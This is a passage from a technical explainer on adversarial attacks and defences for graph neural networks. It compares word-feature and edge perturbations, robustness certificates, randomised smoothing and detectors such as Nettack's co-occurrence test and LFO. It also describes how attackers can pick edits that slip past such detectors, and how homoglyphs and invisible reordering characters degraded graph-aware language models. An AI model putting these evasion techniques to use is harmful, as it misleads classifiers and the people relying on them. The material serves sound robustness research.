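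This match is surprisingly close if changing one edge has as much effect as changing several words. The choice of targets may explain part of it. With one change, almost any sensible attack may succeed on targets that were already close to misclassification, while the best-connected targets resist both kinds. In the same benchmark, a partly random edge change fooled the GCN on 13.2% of Cora targets. But this explanation works less well for larger budgets, where the difference between changing a word and changing an edge should add up.

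Another possibility is that the feature versions of Nettack could also change edges. If so, they might have changed mostly edges, and the results would then resemble those of the edge attack. Ngo and colleagues do not specify whether the edges stayed fixed in the feature experiments. They also describe PubMed's features as binary, although these are usually TF-IDF weights, so it is unclear what one change means on that dataset.

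Ngo and colleagues conclude that feature attacks largely resemble edge attacks, and they leave a closer study for later. Given the uncertainty about the edges, their results are only weak evidence that changing words alone is as effective as changing edges.

### Why well-connected nodes are harder to attack

Success in the feature experiments varied most with the target's degree. On average, the attacks succeeded on 94.85% of low-degree nodes but only 11.92% of high-degree nodes. Ngo and colleagues do not state the budget for these averages, but their edge experiments show the same pattern. For the three strongest edge attacks on Cora, the average success rate was 88% for targets with one neighbour, 61% for five, 31% for ten and 6% for 14. The corresponding rates on Citeseer were 84%, 47%, 35% and 0%. On Cora, the rate rose to 47% at 12 neighbours before falling again, although results at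 that degree varied widely.

The influence weights explain the pattern for features. A target's influence on its own prediction shrinks as 1/(d + 1) when it and its neighbours all have d neighbours, so the number of word edits needed to close a given margin grows roughly in proportion to d + 1. Take two targets with a margin of −0.5, and suppose the attacker has plenty of words with a weight difference of 0.8:

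- With one neighbour, the influence is 0.5 and each edit gains 0.40, so two edits are enough.
- With nine neighbours, the influence is 0.1 and each edit gains 0.08, so the attacker needs seven.

A budget of five would flip the first prediction but not the second.

Well-connected nodes may look safe partly because the attacker's budget stays the same even though nodes with more neighbours take more changes to misclassify. When Zügner and colleagues let the budget grow with the target's degree in their 2018 experiments, this advantage almost disappeared. The attack left only 0.3% of targets with one to five neighbours correctly classified, and only 5% of those with more than 100.

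However, that attack could change edges, and a feature attack has a limit that an edge attack does not. For a target with 99 neighbours, the influence is 0.01, so adding 50 words with a weight difference of 0.8 each raises the margin by only 0.4. An attacker who added 101 edges could give the target more new neighbours than it originally had. To flip such a target with features alone, the attacker would probably also have to edit many of its neighbours.

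The choice of targets has a large effect on published success rates. When Ngo and colleagues included node degree in the selection criteria, the success rate of edge attacks fell by 9.8 points on average, and by about 15 points on PubMed. Tuning the models properly before the attack changed the rates by 5.2 points on average, and by 19 in one case. Differences of a few points between attacks in separate papers may therefore be very weak evidence that one attack is stronger.

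### Guarantees against feature changes

A failed attack does not prove that a prediction is safe, because a better attack might succeed. A robustness certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the prediction. In *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) present what they describe as the first method for producing these certificates for feature changes in graph convolutional networks.

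The certificate uses two budgets. The global budget Q limits the total number of flipped features across all nodes that can influence the target, and the local budget q limits the number in any one node. If the certificate holds, no set of flips within both budgets can change the target's prediction. The guarantee assumes that the edges and trained weights stay fixed, so it covers evasion but not poisoning. It also does not mean that the original prediction was correct.

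In the linear model, the certificate would only require adding up the largest gains. In the five-word example, no two edits could close the margin of −0.97, so the prediction is safe for Q = 2. With Q = 3 and q = 2, the attacker could flip the prediction by making two edits to the target and one to neighbour a, for a total gain of 0.45 + 0.40 + 0.27 = 1.12. With q = 1, the best edits to the three papers add up to only 0.45 + 0.27 + 0.16 = 0.88, so the prediction is safe even if the attacker edits all three.

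For the real GCN, gains no longer simply add up, and checking every possibility is impractical. If 30 Cora papers lie within two steps of the target, there are about 13 trillion ways to flip three of their features. Zügner and Günnemann instead calculate an upper limit on the margin:

1. They keep only the nodes that can influence the target.
2. For each hidden number, they find a lower and an upper bound on its value before ReLU, over all permitted changes.
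3. If both bounds have the same sign, ReLU is simple, since it either leaves the number alone or turns it into 0. If the number could be positive or negative, they replace ReLU with a range of permitted outputs.
4. They let each feature take any value between 0 and 1, and limit the total size of the changes instead of their number.
5. For each wrong class, they find the highest margin that these looser rules allow.

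The third step is the main approximation. Suppose a hidden number could lie anywhere between −1 and 3. For an input of 1, ReLU gives exactly 1, but the looser rule permits any output from 1 to 1.5. The upper limit lies on the straight line joining ReLU's outputs at the ends of the range, which are 0 at −1 and 3 at 3. All the rules are now linear, so a computer can find the highest margin efficiently.

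The looser rules give the attacker more freedom than a real attacker would have, so the highest margin they allow is at least as high as any real attack could reach. If that margin is below zero for every wrong class, the prediction is certainly safe. If it is above zero for any wrong class, a real attack may or may not exist.

Zügner and Günnemann prove that the looser problem has a best solution in which every feature is 0 or 1. That solution is a set of actual feature flips that one can test on the original GCN. If they change the prediction, the target is not robust; otherwise, its robustness remains undecided.

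They could certify only a few nodes as robust in conventionally trained networks, and they proved that many were not robust even for small perturbation budgets. This supports the view that feature attacks are a real weakness of these models, because the proof involves no edge changes.

The bounds can also be used in training. Ordinary training raises the score of the correct class on the unaltered data, while robust training also accounts for how far the permitted changes could lower that score. Zügner and Günnemann include the unlabelled nodes in this process, which matters because labelled nodes are only a small part of the graph. In some cases robust training made nodes four times as likely to receive a certificate, with little loss of accuracy.

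*Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) computes tighter bounds than earlier work, and does so faster. It uses abstract interpretation, a technique from program verification that tracks whole sets of possible values through a calculation. The tighter bounds should leave fewer targets undecided, and they can also be used in training.

Edge changes need a different certificate because they alter the averaging weights. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) provides one for a class of models related to PageRank, the method for ranking web pages by their links. Its method computes the worst case exactly for many kinds of attacker. But separate guarantees for words and edges do not guarantee robustness when both change, because a prediction might survive any one word change or any one edge change and still flip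 when an attacker makes one of each.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the inside of the network. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of the data, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. A small attack can change the mix of copies only slightly, which limits how many votes it can change.

Bojchevski and colleagues adapted this idea in 2020 to sparse binary data, which needs separate probabilities for adding and deleting features. For example, if a Cora paper contains 20 of the 1,433 words and every entry flips with probability 0.1, an average copy loses two words and gains about 141, so nearly all its words are random. If present words instead disappear with probability 0.6 and absent words appear with probability 0.01, an average copy loses 12 words and gains about 14.

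With these probabilities, suppose the network chooses the original class for 90% of the copies, and an attacker then adds one word. Before the attack, that word was missing from 99% of the copies. After it, the word is missing from 60%, because the random deletion still removes it that often. In the worst case for the defender, every vote for the original class came from copies without the word. The share of votes then falls to

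0.90 × 0.60 / 0.99 = 0.545.

This is still a majority, so no single added word can change the result. With two added words, the worst-case share is 33%, so the result is no longer guaranteed. Deletions are less of a threat in this example. The worst-case share is 55% after three deletions and 26% after four, so no three deletions can change the result.

The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network's single prediction. The defender has to estimate the 90% from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. The method works for any network because it needs only the network's predictions.

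### Limiting how far the scores can move

A certificate deals with the worst case for one target. In 2024, Abbahaddou and colleagues instead derived an upper bound on a network's expected robustness to feature attacks. Ngo and colleagues explain that this bound led to GCORN, a GCN that keeps its weight matrices close to orthonormal, meaning that their columns have lengths close to 1 and are nearly at right angles to each other.

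It is easy to see why this could help. Multiplying a list of numbers by such a matrix cannot make the list longer, where length means the square root of the sum of squares. ReLU cannot move two values further apart either. If an attacker changes paper u's features by a length of δ, the target's list of scores can therefore move by at most

s(v, u) · δ.

The influence weight from the linear model is thus an upper limit in the nonlinear one. Flipping four words gives δ = 2, so with an influence of 0.25 the scores can move by at most 0.5. In an ordinary GCN, the limit is larger if the weight matrices stretch their inputs. Limiting the weights keeps these movements smaller, but it also limits how far apart the original scores can be, so it does not necessarily reduce the number of flipped predictions.

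Ngo and colleagues tested GCORN only against edge attacks. With one edge change on Cora and no retraining, their seven attacks succeeded on an average of 22.3% of targets against GCORN and 26.7% against the undefended GCN. GNNGuard, which reduces the weight of edges between dissimilar nodes, lowered the average to 7.4%. These results are weak evidence of how well GCORN resists feature attacks, its intended purpose, because Ngo and colleagues ran those attacks only on undefended models. They also left certificates out of the benchmark because most of the defences they studied had no compatible way to produce them.

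## Whether feature changes are harder to notice than edge changes

Feature changes have one clear advantage over edge changes for an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, because they don't affect any statistic that describes only the links. But they do leave traces in the features. In tests on Cora, one trained detector picked out altered words about as well as another picked out added edges.

### Tests that use only the links

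Many tests compare a statistic of the whole graph before and after the attack. Zügner and colleagues built one into Nettack, based on node degrees. In many networks, the number of nodes with degree d falls roughly as a power of d. The test estimates this power for the original graph, the altered graph and the two combined. It then computes Λ, which is twice the gain in log-likelihood from using a separate power for each graph instead of a shared one. Nettack rejects any edge edit that would raise Λ to about 0.004 or more.

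That threshold would flag 95% of pairs of independent samples from the same distribution, but it may be less strict for an altered graph. An altered graph shares nearly all its degrees with the original, so Λ starts at 0 and a few edits may barely move it.

A feature attack leaves Λ at exactly 0 and does not change the clustering coefficient, the share of a node's pairs of neighbours that are linked, so no test on either statistic can detect altered words, however many there are.

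These tests also miss small edge attacks, so this is less of an advantage than it seems. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common choice, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. On a graph with Cora's 2,708 papers, the gap becomes significant at the usual 5% level when about 100 papers have moved past the same degree. An attacker who adds five edges to one target changes the degrees of only six papers.

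*On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how large an edge attack on Cora has to be before statistical tests detect it. It used two tests on node degrees, one on clustering and one on the similarity between neighbours. When the attacker tried to avoid detection, none of the four tests gave a significant result until the added edges exceeded 10% of the original number, which is more than 500 edges.

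The attacker could also avoid the test by generating four times as many candidate edges as needed and repeatedly adding the one that disturbed the statistic least. This reduced the noticeability scores by 64% to 100%, while the attack lost at most two percentage points of its effect on accuracy. These tests would therefore probably miss changes to both edges and words in a targeted attack limited to one to five changes.

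### Hiding among many features

Across the whole graph, the large number of features adds little to the argument that feature changes are harder to notice than edge changes. Cora's feature matrix has about 3.9 million entries, and about 3.7 million pairs of papers could have an edge.

The argument works better for a single paper. Suppose a paper has 20 words and four neighbours. Someone checking for one added word has to consider 21 words, but someone checking for one added edge has to consider only five edges. Judging a word may be quicker than judging a citation, though, so checking the words isn't necessarily more work.

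With real-valued features, an attacker can also use many tiny shifts, as in the earlier example with 1,000 features. In sensor readings, these could easily pass for measurement error. They are harder to hide in TF-IDF word weights, which are exactly 0 for any word a paper lacks. If an attacker shifts all 500 features of a PubMed paper, the paper gets small weights for words that do not appear in it, and some of these weights may be negative.

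Fractional changes to binary features are even easier to find, because a defender can check that every entry is 0 or 1. An attack on binary data therefore has to add or remove whole words to have any chance of going unnoticed. Jo and colleagues point out that several attacks, including Ma and colleagues' RWCS, make fractional changes.

### Nettack's co-occurrence test

A whole word can still look out of place beside the other words in a paper. Zügner and colleagues considered a test based on how often each word occurs in the dataset, but it would miss two words appearing together for the first time. Nettack therefore checks which words have appeared together before.

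The check uses a second graph, in which each node is a word. Two words have an edge between them if at least one paper in the original data contains both. Let E(i, j) be 1 if words i and j have such an edge and 0 otherwise, and let d(j) be the number of words that have appeared with word j. Now imagine a random walker who picks one of the words in paper u, with equal probability, and then moves to one of the words that have appeared with it. If S(u) is the set of words originally in the paper, the walker reaches word i with probability

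p(i | S(u)) = (1 / |S(u)|) · Σ E(i, j) / d(j),

where the sum runs over the words j in S(u). The probability is highest when word i has appeared with every word in the paper, because every E(i, j) is then 1. Nettack permits the attacker to add word i only if its probability is more than half of that maximum. Zügner and colleagues say that they simply picked this threshold.

Suppose a paper contains four words, which have appeared with 40, 100, 400 and 800 other words. The highest possible probability is

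(1/40 + 1/100 + 1/400 + 1/800) / 4 = 0.0097,

so the threshold is 0.0048. The attacker considers two new words:

- One has appeared only with the first word. Its probability is (1/40) / 4 = 0.0063, so Nettack permits it.
- The other has appeared with the remaining three words, but never with the first. Its probability is 0.0034, so Nettack rejects it.

Specialised words dominate the result because they have appeared with few other words. This is intentional. General words turn up almost everywhere, so if a new word has appeared only with them, we learn little about whether it belongs in this paper.

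Deletions always pass the co-occurrence test, because removing a word cannot create a new combination, but they can still be suspicious. In the earlier five-word example, the attack deleted both of the target's original words and added another. A defender who counted the words in each paper or looked for missing standard terms might detect this, but the co-occurrence test would not.

The test has two other gaps. It counts a combination as familiar even if it occurred in only one paper. It also compares each new word only with the paper's original words, so an attacker could add two words that have never appeared together, provided each fits the original text.

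### What the test changes in practice

Zügner and colleagues list the ten words that Nettack altered most often in each of three classes of Cora-ML papers, with and without its constraints. These words account for roughly half of all the word changes. For each word, the list also gives the number of times it originally occurred in that class. The averages are:

| Class of the altered papers | With constraints | Without constraints |
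|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 21.7 | 4.0 |
| Theory | 11.5 | 1.2 |
| Probabilistic models | 7.3 | 1.1 |

Without constraints, 11 of the 30 words had never occurred in the class, including "david" for neural networks and "chemical" and "robots" for probabilistic models. With constraints, every word had occurred at least once, and in the neural network papers Nettack mostly altered words such as "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference", which a reader would hardly find strange in a machine learning paper.

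The attack still succeeded under the constraints, as Zügner and colleagues show by plotting the surrogate model's average margin with and without them. That version of Nettack could also change edges, so the plot does not show how much the co-occurrence test alone weakens a feature attack.

Some of the permitted words were still rare. "Reported" appeared only once among the probabilistic models papers, and "acquisition" only once among the theory papers. A word that passes the test has some connection with the paper's specialised words, but a more sensitive detector might still flag it.

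### A detector that learns which words belong

Jo and colleagues built such a detector, called LFO (learnable feature scorer). It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. LFO gives each entry in a possibly altered feature matrix a score that estimates how likely the entry is to be genuine.

The defender does not know which entries the attacker changed, so LFO has to learn from the altered data. During training, it treats the words present in each paper as genuine and a random sample of absent words as examples of words that don't belong. Some of the present words come from the attacker, so training leaves out the present words with the lowest scores to limit the damage. After training, a low score for a present word suggests that the attacker added it.

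Jo and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen altered entry as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so the defender does not have to choose a cut-off.

LFO was tested on Cora against RWCS and the feature version of Metattack. The comparison was a score based on Nettack's co-occurrence test, in which a lower walking probability counted as more suspicious.

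| Attack rate | RWCS, co-occurrence | RWCS, LFO | Metattack, co-occurrence | Metattack, LFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.522 | 0.769 | 0.715 | 0.944 |
| 8% | 0.574 | 0.895 | 0.736 | 0.939 |
| 12% | 0.583 | 0.935 | 0.751 | 0.941 |
| 16% | 0.626 | 0.940 | 0.765 | 0.943 |

The co-occurrence score did little better than guessing against the smallest RWCS attack. This is surprising, because RWCS doesn't take into account which words usually appear together. One possible reason is that it adds the same words to every paper it attacks. The defender calculates co-occurrence from the altered data, so the other attacked papers make those combinations look common.

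LFO did much better, but these results probably overstate how easily a defender would find a careful attack. Neither RWCS nor Metattack chooses words to fit the paper. An attacker could run a detector like LFO and avoid the words it ranks as suspicious, much as Nettack avoids words that fail the co-occurrence test. The attack rates are also much higher than in a targeted attack that flips five words in one paper. LFO's AUROC against RWCS was lowest at the smallest rate and might be lower still for a handful of changes.

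It is also unclear whether the scores can reveal deleted words. A high score for an absent word might suggest that someone removed it, but training uses absent words as examples of words that don't belong. Jo and colleagues give no separate results for deletions.

### Comparing features with edges

The LFO experiment compares two ways of detecting altered features, but it does not compare features with edges. The main part of Jo and colleagues' work contains similar figures for edges, and the closest match is Metattack on Cora. The edge attack added or removed edges at a rate of 10%, between the 8% and 12% rates for features.

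| Kind of detector | Altered edges (10%) | Altered features (8% and 12%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.840 (similarity of the two papers) | 0.736 and 0.751 (co-occurrence) |
| Trained detector | 0.894 (LEO) | 0.939 and 0.941 (LFO) |

Jo and colleagues made LFO by extending LEO (learnable edge scorer), an edge detector that combines two graph neural networks with a direct measure of similarity between an edge's two nodes. Against the other four edge attacks on Cora, LEO's AUROC ranged from 0.874 to 0.941.

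Altered features were harder to find than altered edges with the fixed rules, but slightly easier with the trained detectors. The comparison is rough, because the detectors differ and a 10% change in edges is not equivalent to a 10% change in features. Still, it gives little support to the claim that feature changes are generally harder to notice. They may seem harder to notice partly because the co-occurrence rule is weak.

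Even a detector with a high AUROC can leave an inspector with many entries to check. An AUROC of 0.94 means that, on average, 6% of genuine entries look more suspicious than an altered one. If every paper in Cora had 20 words, that would be about 3,250 words. If the inspector already suspects one paper, only about one of its 20 genuine words would rank above the altered word, assuming the ranking is equally good within that paper. For edges, an AUROC of 0.894 corresponds to about 560 genuine edges across Cora, or fewer than one of a typical paper's four. Both detectors are therefore much more useful for checking a suspicious node than for searching the whole graph.

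### Filters based on similarity

The similarity rule works for edges because linked papers tend to have words in common. Wu and colleagues used this in a defence they proposed alongside their integrated-gradients attack. The defence removes edges between papers with low Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words the two papers share divided by the number that appear in either. If each paper has 20 words and they share six, the similarity is 6/34, or 0.18. If they share one, it is 1/39, or 0.03. A cut-off of 0.05 would keep the first edge and remove the second.

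When an attacker alters features instead, the suspicious edges may all be genuine. Suppose the attacker deletes two of the six shared words from one paper and adds a word that the other lacks. The similarity falls from 0.18 to 0.11 (4/35), and the filter keeps the edge. If the attacker instead deletes three words that the neighbour lacks, the similarity rises to 0.19, so the paper looks more like its neighbour than it did before the attack.

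A larger feature change might push the similarity below the cut-off, but the filter would then remove a genuine edge and leave the altered words in place, which could make things worse. If the filter removed all the edges of a target with three neighbours, the target's influence on its own prediction in the linear model would rise from 0.25 to 1. The altered words would count four times as much, and the neighbours would no longer help to correct the prediction.

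An attacker who can change both words and edges can choose the words so that the filter doesn't remove a new edge. Suppose the target and a paper from another class share only one word, so the filter would remove a new edge between them. Adding three of the other paper's words to the target raises the similarity from 0.03 to 4/39, or 0.10, and the filter keeps the edge. Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* that similarity-based defences fail when an attacker has altered the features, because these defences rely on the features being clean.

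Similarity can also help a defender look for suspicious nodes. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, define a node's homophily without using its label:

h(u) = cos(x(u), Σ x(v) / √(d(u) d(v))),

where the sum runs over the neighbours v of u. This is the cosine similarity between a node's features and a weighted sum of its neighbours' features. Unlike tests on degrees or clustering, a test on homophily can respond to a feature attack. If a node's own words change a lot, its similarity to all its neighbours may fall at once.

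Chen and colleagues studied fake nodes, whose features the attacker can choose freely. They started with a fake node that had the same effect as an added edge, then improved its features by projected gradient descent. They proved that, in their setting, the node's similarity to the target never increased at any step. These attacks produced a distinct group of nodes with unusually low homophily, while attacks that added edges between existing nodes caused only minor changes. Filters that removed edges between dissimilar nodes therefore worked well against the fake nodes.

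In tests with 38 defence models on six datasets, adding a penalty for disturbing homophily to the attacker's objective made the fake nodes harder to filter out and the attack stronger than earlier injection attacks. Freely chosen features are thus easy to notice when the attacker considers only the prediction, but much less so when the attacker also tries to match the neighbouring nodes. These results concern injected nodes. An attacker who edits words in an existing paper starts from features that already suit the paper's neighbours, so a small edit probably disturbs homophily less.

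### When an edit changes the right answer

An edit can pass every statistical test and still fail to be a true adversarial attack. If the attacker replaces a neural network paper's abstract with one about Bayesian inference, a model that changes its prediction may be right to do so. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) call an edit adversarial only if it meets three conditions:

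- The model's prediction was right before the edit.
- The right answer is still the same after the edit.
- The model's prediction is wrong after the edit.

The second condition is hard to check on a real graph, so they generated artificial graphs for which they could calculate each node's most likely class exactly. Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two classes. The probability of an edge between two nodes was 0.63% if they were in the same class and 0.15% if not, which gives a typical node about as many same-class and different-class edges as in Cora. Node features were drawn at random around a different average for each class, and a parameter K set the distance between the averages in standard deviations. With K = 1, the best possible classifier was right 68.4% of the time using only a node's features and 91.7% of the time when it also used the edges.

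With K = 1, adding one edge to a node of the other class changed the right answer for 9.1% of targets, and adding three changed it for 46.8%. A budget equal to the target's degree plus two, which Zügner and colleagues used for Nettack, changed it for 99.4%. At K = 5, when the features were very informative, the same budget changed it for only 9.1%. If real citation networks behave similarly, some successful edge attacks may have changed the right answer along with the prediction.

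Gosch and colleagues attacked only edges, but their model can also be used to calculate the effect of changing features. Adding an edge to a node of the other class shifts the log-odds between the two classes by ln(0.63/0.15), or about 1.4. Moving the target's features by a distance t towards the other class's average shifts the log-odds by K · t, where K is the distance between the two class averages. To match one edge, the features have to move by 1.4 at K = 1, which is further than the distance between the averages, but only by about 0.3 at K = 5. A moderate feature edit is therefore less likely than an added edge to change the correct answer when features reveal little about the class, and more likely when they reveal a lot.

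In this model, the right answer for a target node depends on its features, its links and the known classes of the other nodes. Once a neighbour's class is known, its features add no information about the target. An indirect attack that edits those features therefore cannot change the right answer, although it can change a GCN's prediction. Any such attack that flips a correct prediction is adversarial in the strict sense.

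Real papers are less clear-cut, because their words both describe their topic and provide evidence about it. An attacker who edits a paper's database entry doesn't change what the paper is about, but when authors rewrite their own abstract, the topic may have changed. Flipping one to five of a paper's words usually doesn't change its topic, though this is less certain when those words make up most of the entry.

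### The cost of making the edit

An edit that is hard to notice may also be hard to make. Fan, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations*, say that changing features or removing links in real social networks, such as Facebook and Twitter, is much harder than adding fake links, and they give this as a reason for studying only added edges. They cite earlier work for this claim but do not measure the difficulty themselves.

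Edges are plausibly easier to change than features for an attacker who does not control the target account, because sending a friend request is easier than breaking into the account and editing its profile. The argument is weaker for users who edit their own profiles, since they can do that alone but may need someone else's consent to add a link. Chen and colleagues, like Zhao and Zhang, prefer to add fake nodes because changing existing parts of a graph is often impractical.

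In a citation network, the difficulty of changing a feature or an edge depends mainly on timing. Before publication, an author can add a word to the abstract or a paper to the references with about the same effort, and after publication both are difficult to change. There is no general reason to assume that features are harder to change than edges, so a comparison of feature and edge attacks has to specify what the attacker controls.

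### Features that come from text

The difficulty of an attack also depends on whether the attacker has to produce readable text. Most of the attacks so far edit a node's numerical features directly. In a text-attributed graph, each node has a piece of text that another program turns into features for the model. An attacker who can change only the text has to find wording that produces the desired features.

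When features record which words are present, it is inconvenient but possible to write text that produces the changed features. The attacker has to fit the chosen words into sensible sentences, which may need other words that work against the attack. A word that raises the margin by 0.40 is less useful if its sentence also needs a word that lowers it by 0.15. The problem is harder when a language model turns the text into a long list of real numbers, because the list that best suits the attack may not match any text.

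*Intruding with Words* (2024) studies node injection attacks using the text of the injected nodes instead of their feature vectors. Its experiments use GPT-3.5-turbo to generate text. Readable text allows a more realistic test of whether people would notice the attack, because a moderator would normally read a post or an abstract and never see its feature vector.

Olatunji and colleagues attacked two graph-aware language models, LLaGA and GraphPrompter, by editing nodes' existing text. In both, a large language model predicts a node's class from information about its text and links. One kind of edit replaced letters with homoglyphs, characters from other alphabets that look the same. The other inserted invisible control characters that change the order in which letters are displayed, so that scrambled text looks normal.

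The attack chose these edits by searching for changes that would most alter a translation of the text from English into French. It did not use the node classifier; the assumption was that text with a wrong translation would also mislead the classifier. The number of edits could not exceed 10% of the average text length. For comparison, Olatunji and colleagues used Metattack to change 10% of the edges. The table shows accuracy when the attacker altered the data only after training.

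| Attack | LLaGA, Citeseer | GraphPrompter, Citeseer | LLaGA, PubMed | GraphPrompter, PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Edges (Metattack) | 50% | 56% | 73% | 77% |
| Homoglyphs | 32% | 52% | 36% | 55% |
| Reordering | 20% | 27% | 28% | 42% |

Both kinds of text edit did more damage than the edge changes in every case. The budgets are not equivalent, since altering 10% of the characters could affect a large share of the words. But the experiment shows that a feature attack can be very strong and still be invisible to someone reading the text.

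A simple program that checks English text for unusual characters should find many homoglyphs and control characters, because they have different codes from ordinary letters. Olatunji and colleagues propose a defence, GaLGuard, that instead asks GPT-4 Turbo to find and correct suspicious text, then applies a similarity filter and other protection to the graph. Their main results for GaLGuard are against Metattack, which changed only edges in these experiments, so these results provide little evidence of how well the correction step repairs altered text.

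Homoglyphs could also affect an ordinary GCN that uses a fixed vocabulary. If an attacker replaced one letter of "bayesian" with an identical-looking character, a program that matched words exactly would miss the word and record a 0, even though readers would still see it in the abstract. The change would pass Nettack's co-occurrence test because it is a deletion.

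## How explanation methods score node features

An explainer estimates how much each input affected one prediction, while a detector such as LFO estimates whether a word belongs in a paper, so a word can score high on one measure and low on the other. Some explainers score every word in every paper separately, while others give each word one score for a whole group of papers. Only separate scores can point to a single altered entry.

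### Dividing up a prediction

The linear model lets us calculate each word's contribution exactly and compare the explainers' scores with it. In the earlier five-word example, the original class led the attacker's class by 0.97 before the attack, so the margin was −0.97. Each word present contributed to that lead its paper's influence multiplied by the word's weight difference, with the sign reversed.

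| Word | Target v | Neighbour a | Neighbour b | All three papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.45 | +0.27 | 0 | +0.72 |
| 2 | +0.30 | 0 | +0.12 | +0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| All words | +0.75 | +0.12 | +0.10 | +0.97 |

The right-hand column alone shows that word 1 mattered most, but not which paper it was in. The bottom row alone shows that the target's own words mattered most, but not which ones. In a real GCN, the effect of one word depends on the others, so no single table is correct and each explainer has to approximate.

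### Gradients and gradient times input

The simplest score is the gradient of the model's output f with respect to feature i of node u, ∂f/∂X(u, i). The inspector needs access to the model's weights, or at least its gradients, and gets one score for each feature of each node.

In the linear model, the gradients of the lead for the target's five word features are 0.45, 0.30, −0.40, −0.25 and −0.05. Word 3 has the second-largest gradient in magnitude, although the target does not contain it. A gradient measures how a small increase in a feature would change the lead, so a large one can belong either to a word that supports the prediction or to an absent word that would have changed it. Nettack chooses its edits using the same gradients, up to sign.

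Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value removes the absent words:

X(u, i) · ∂f/∂X(u, i).

In the linear model, this reproduces every entry in the table above. But a word with a feature value of 0 always gets a score of 0, even if its absence was important.

*ReconXF* (Sahoo, Joshi and Mishra, 2025) arranges both kinds of score in a table with one row per node and one column per feature. Row i explains the prediction for node i using only that node's own features. A table of the same shape can also explain one node's prediction using the features of every node around it. An inspector looking for an indirect attack needs the second kind, because the altered words are in the neighbours.

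Explanation scores also depend on the choice of output f. If f is the score of one class, a word that raises all class scores equally gets a high explanation score, although it has no effect on which class the model predicts. Using the difference between two class scores as f avoids this.

*Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) describes gradient explanations as often noisy and prone to saturation, where the output stops responding to a feature that still matters. Suppose the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B), where A and B are each 1 if a particular word is present and 0 if it is absent. The output is 1 if at least one of the words is present and 0 otherwise. When both are present, a small change to either value has no effect, so both gradients are 0, and so are their products with the feature values, even though the prediction depends entirely on having at least one of the words.

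### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients, which Wu and colleagues used to choose attack edits, deals with saturation by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input. As in the attack, each feature's score is that average multiplied by the feature's change from the baseline. For node classification, *GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) uses a baseline of all zeros and 50 steps along the path. It varies only the features of the node being explained, but the same calculation can include its neighbours' features.

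In the example with A and B, both gradients are 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so each word gets 0.5. The scores add up to 1, the full difference between the output with both words and the output with neither. The scores always add up to f(input) − f(baseline), apart from small approximation errors. This property is called completeness.

The scores therefore explain a difference from the baseline, so they change if the baseline does. The table shows two of the target's words in the linear model, assuming for the middle row that each word occurs in 10% of papers.

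| Baseline | Word 1 (present) | Word 3 (absent) |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.45 | 0 |
| Word frequencies | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| All ones | 0 | 0.40 |

With a baseline of zeros, only words in the paper can get a score, while a baseline of ones scores only absent words. Sahoo and Mishra call zero the natural choice for word data because it means that a word is absent. That is reasonable for finding which words support a prediction, but it misses any effect of a missing word. A baseline of word frequencies can score both present and absent words, though it gives little weight to the absence of a rare word.

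### GNNExplainer's masks

GNNExplainer looks for a small part of the input that is enough to preserve the prediction. Ying and colleagues state the goal as maximising the mutual information between the model's prediction Y and E, the edges and features that the explanation keeps:

H(Y) − H(Y | E).

Here H measures the uncertainty of the prediction. The first term is fixed because the model is already trained, so the task is to make the prediction as certain as possible given only the selected input. To explain why the model predicted a particular class, Ying and colleagues replace the second term with the negative log-probability of that class.

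Because there are too many possible selections of edges and features to try them all, GNNExplainer gives each edge and each feature a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. Penalties favour small explanations and weights close to 0 or 1. The final weights form an edge mask and a feature mask.

In the original GNNExplainer paper, the feature mask has one entry per feature, shared by all nodes in the explanation. This mask corresponds to the right-hand column of the first table. GNNExplainer can keep word 1 in all three papers or suppress it in all three, but it cannot keep the word in the target while suppressing it in neighbour a. The edge mask may show that neighbour a matters, but the two masks together do not show which paper's copy of word 1 was decisive.

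The original method also doesn't simply replace suppressed features with zeros. It computes

X = Z + (X_S − Z) ⊙ F,

where X_S holds the actual features of the nodes in the explanation, F is the feature mask, ⊙ multiplies matching entries and Z contains values drawn at random from the data. If a feature's weight in F is 1, it keeps its actual value. If the weight is 0, it takes the random value. Ying and colleagues introduced this because a feature can be important even when its value is close to zero, and replacing a 0 with another 0 would never reveal that.

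Suppose the target lacks word 3, and adding it would reduce the original class's lead by 0.40. If GNNExplainer suppresses word 3, some of the random draws insert it into the target and weaken the prediction. Keeping the word's actual value of 0 avoids this, so the absence of word 3 can get a high score. But the effect is small for rare words. If word 3 occurs in 1% of papers, it appears in only 1% of the draws, and suppressing it reduces the lead by 0.004 on average.

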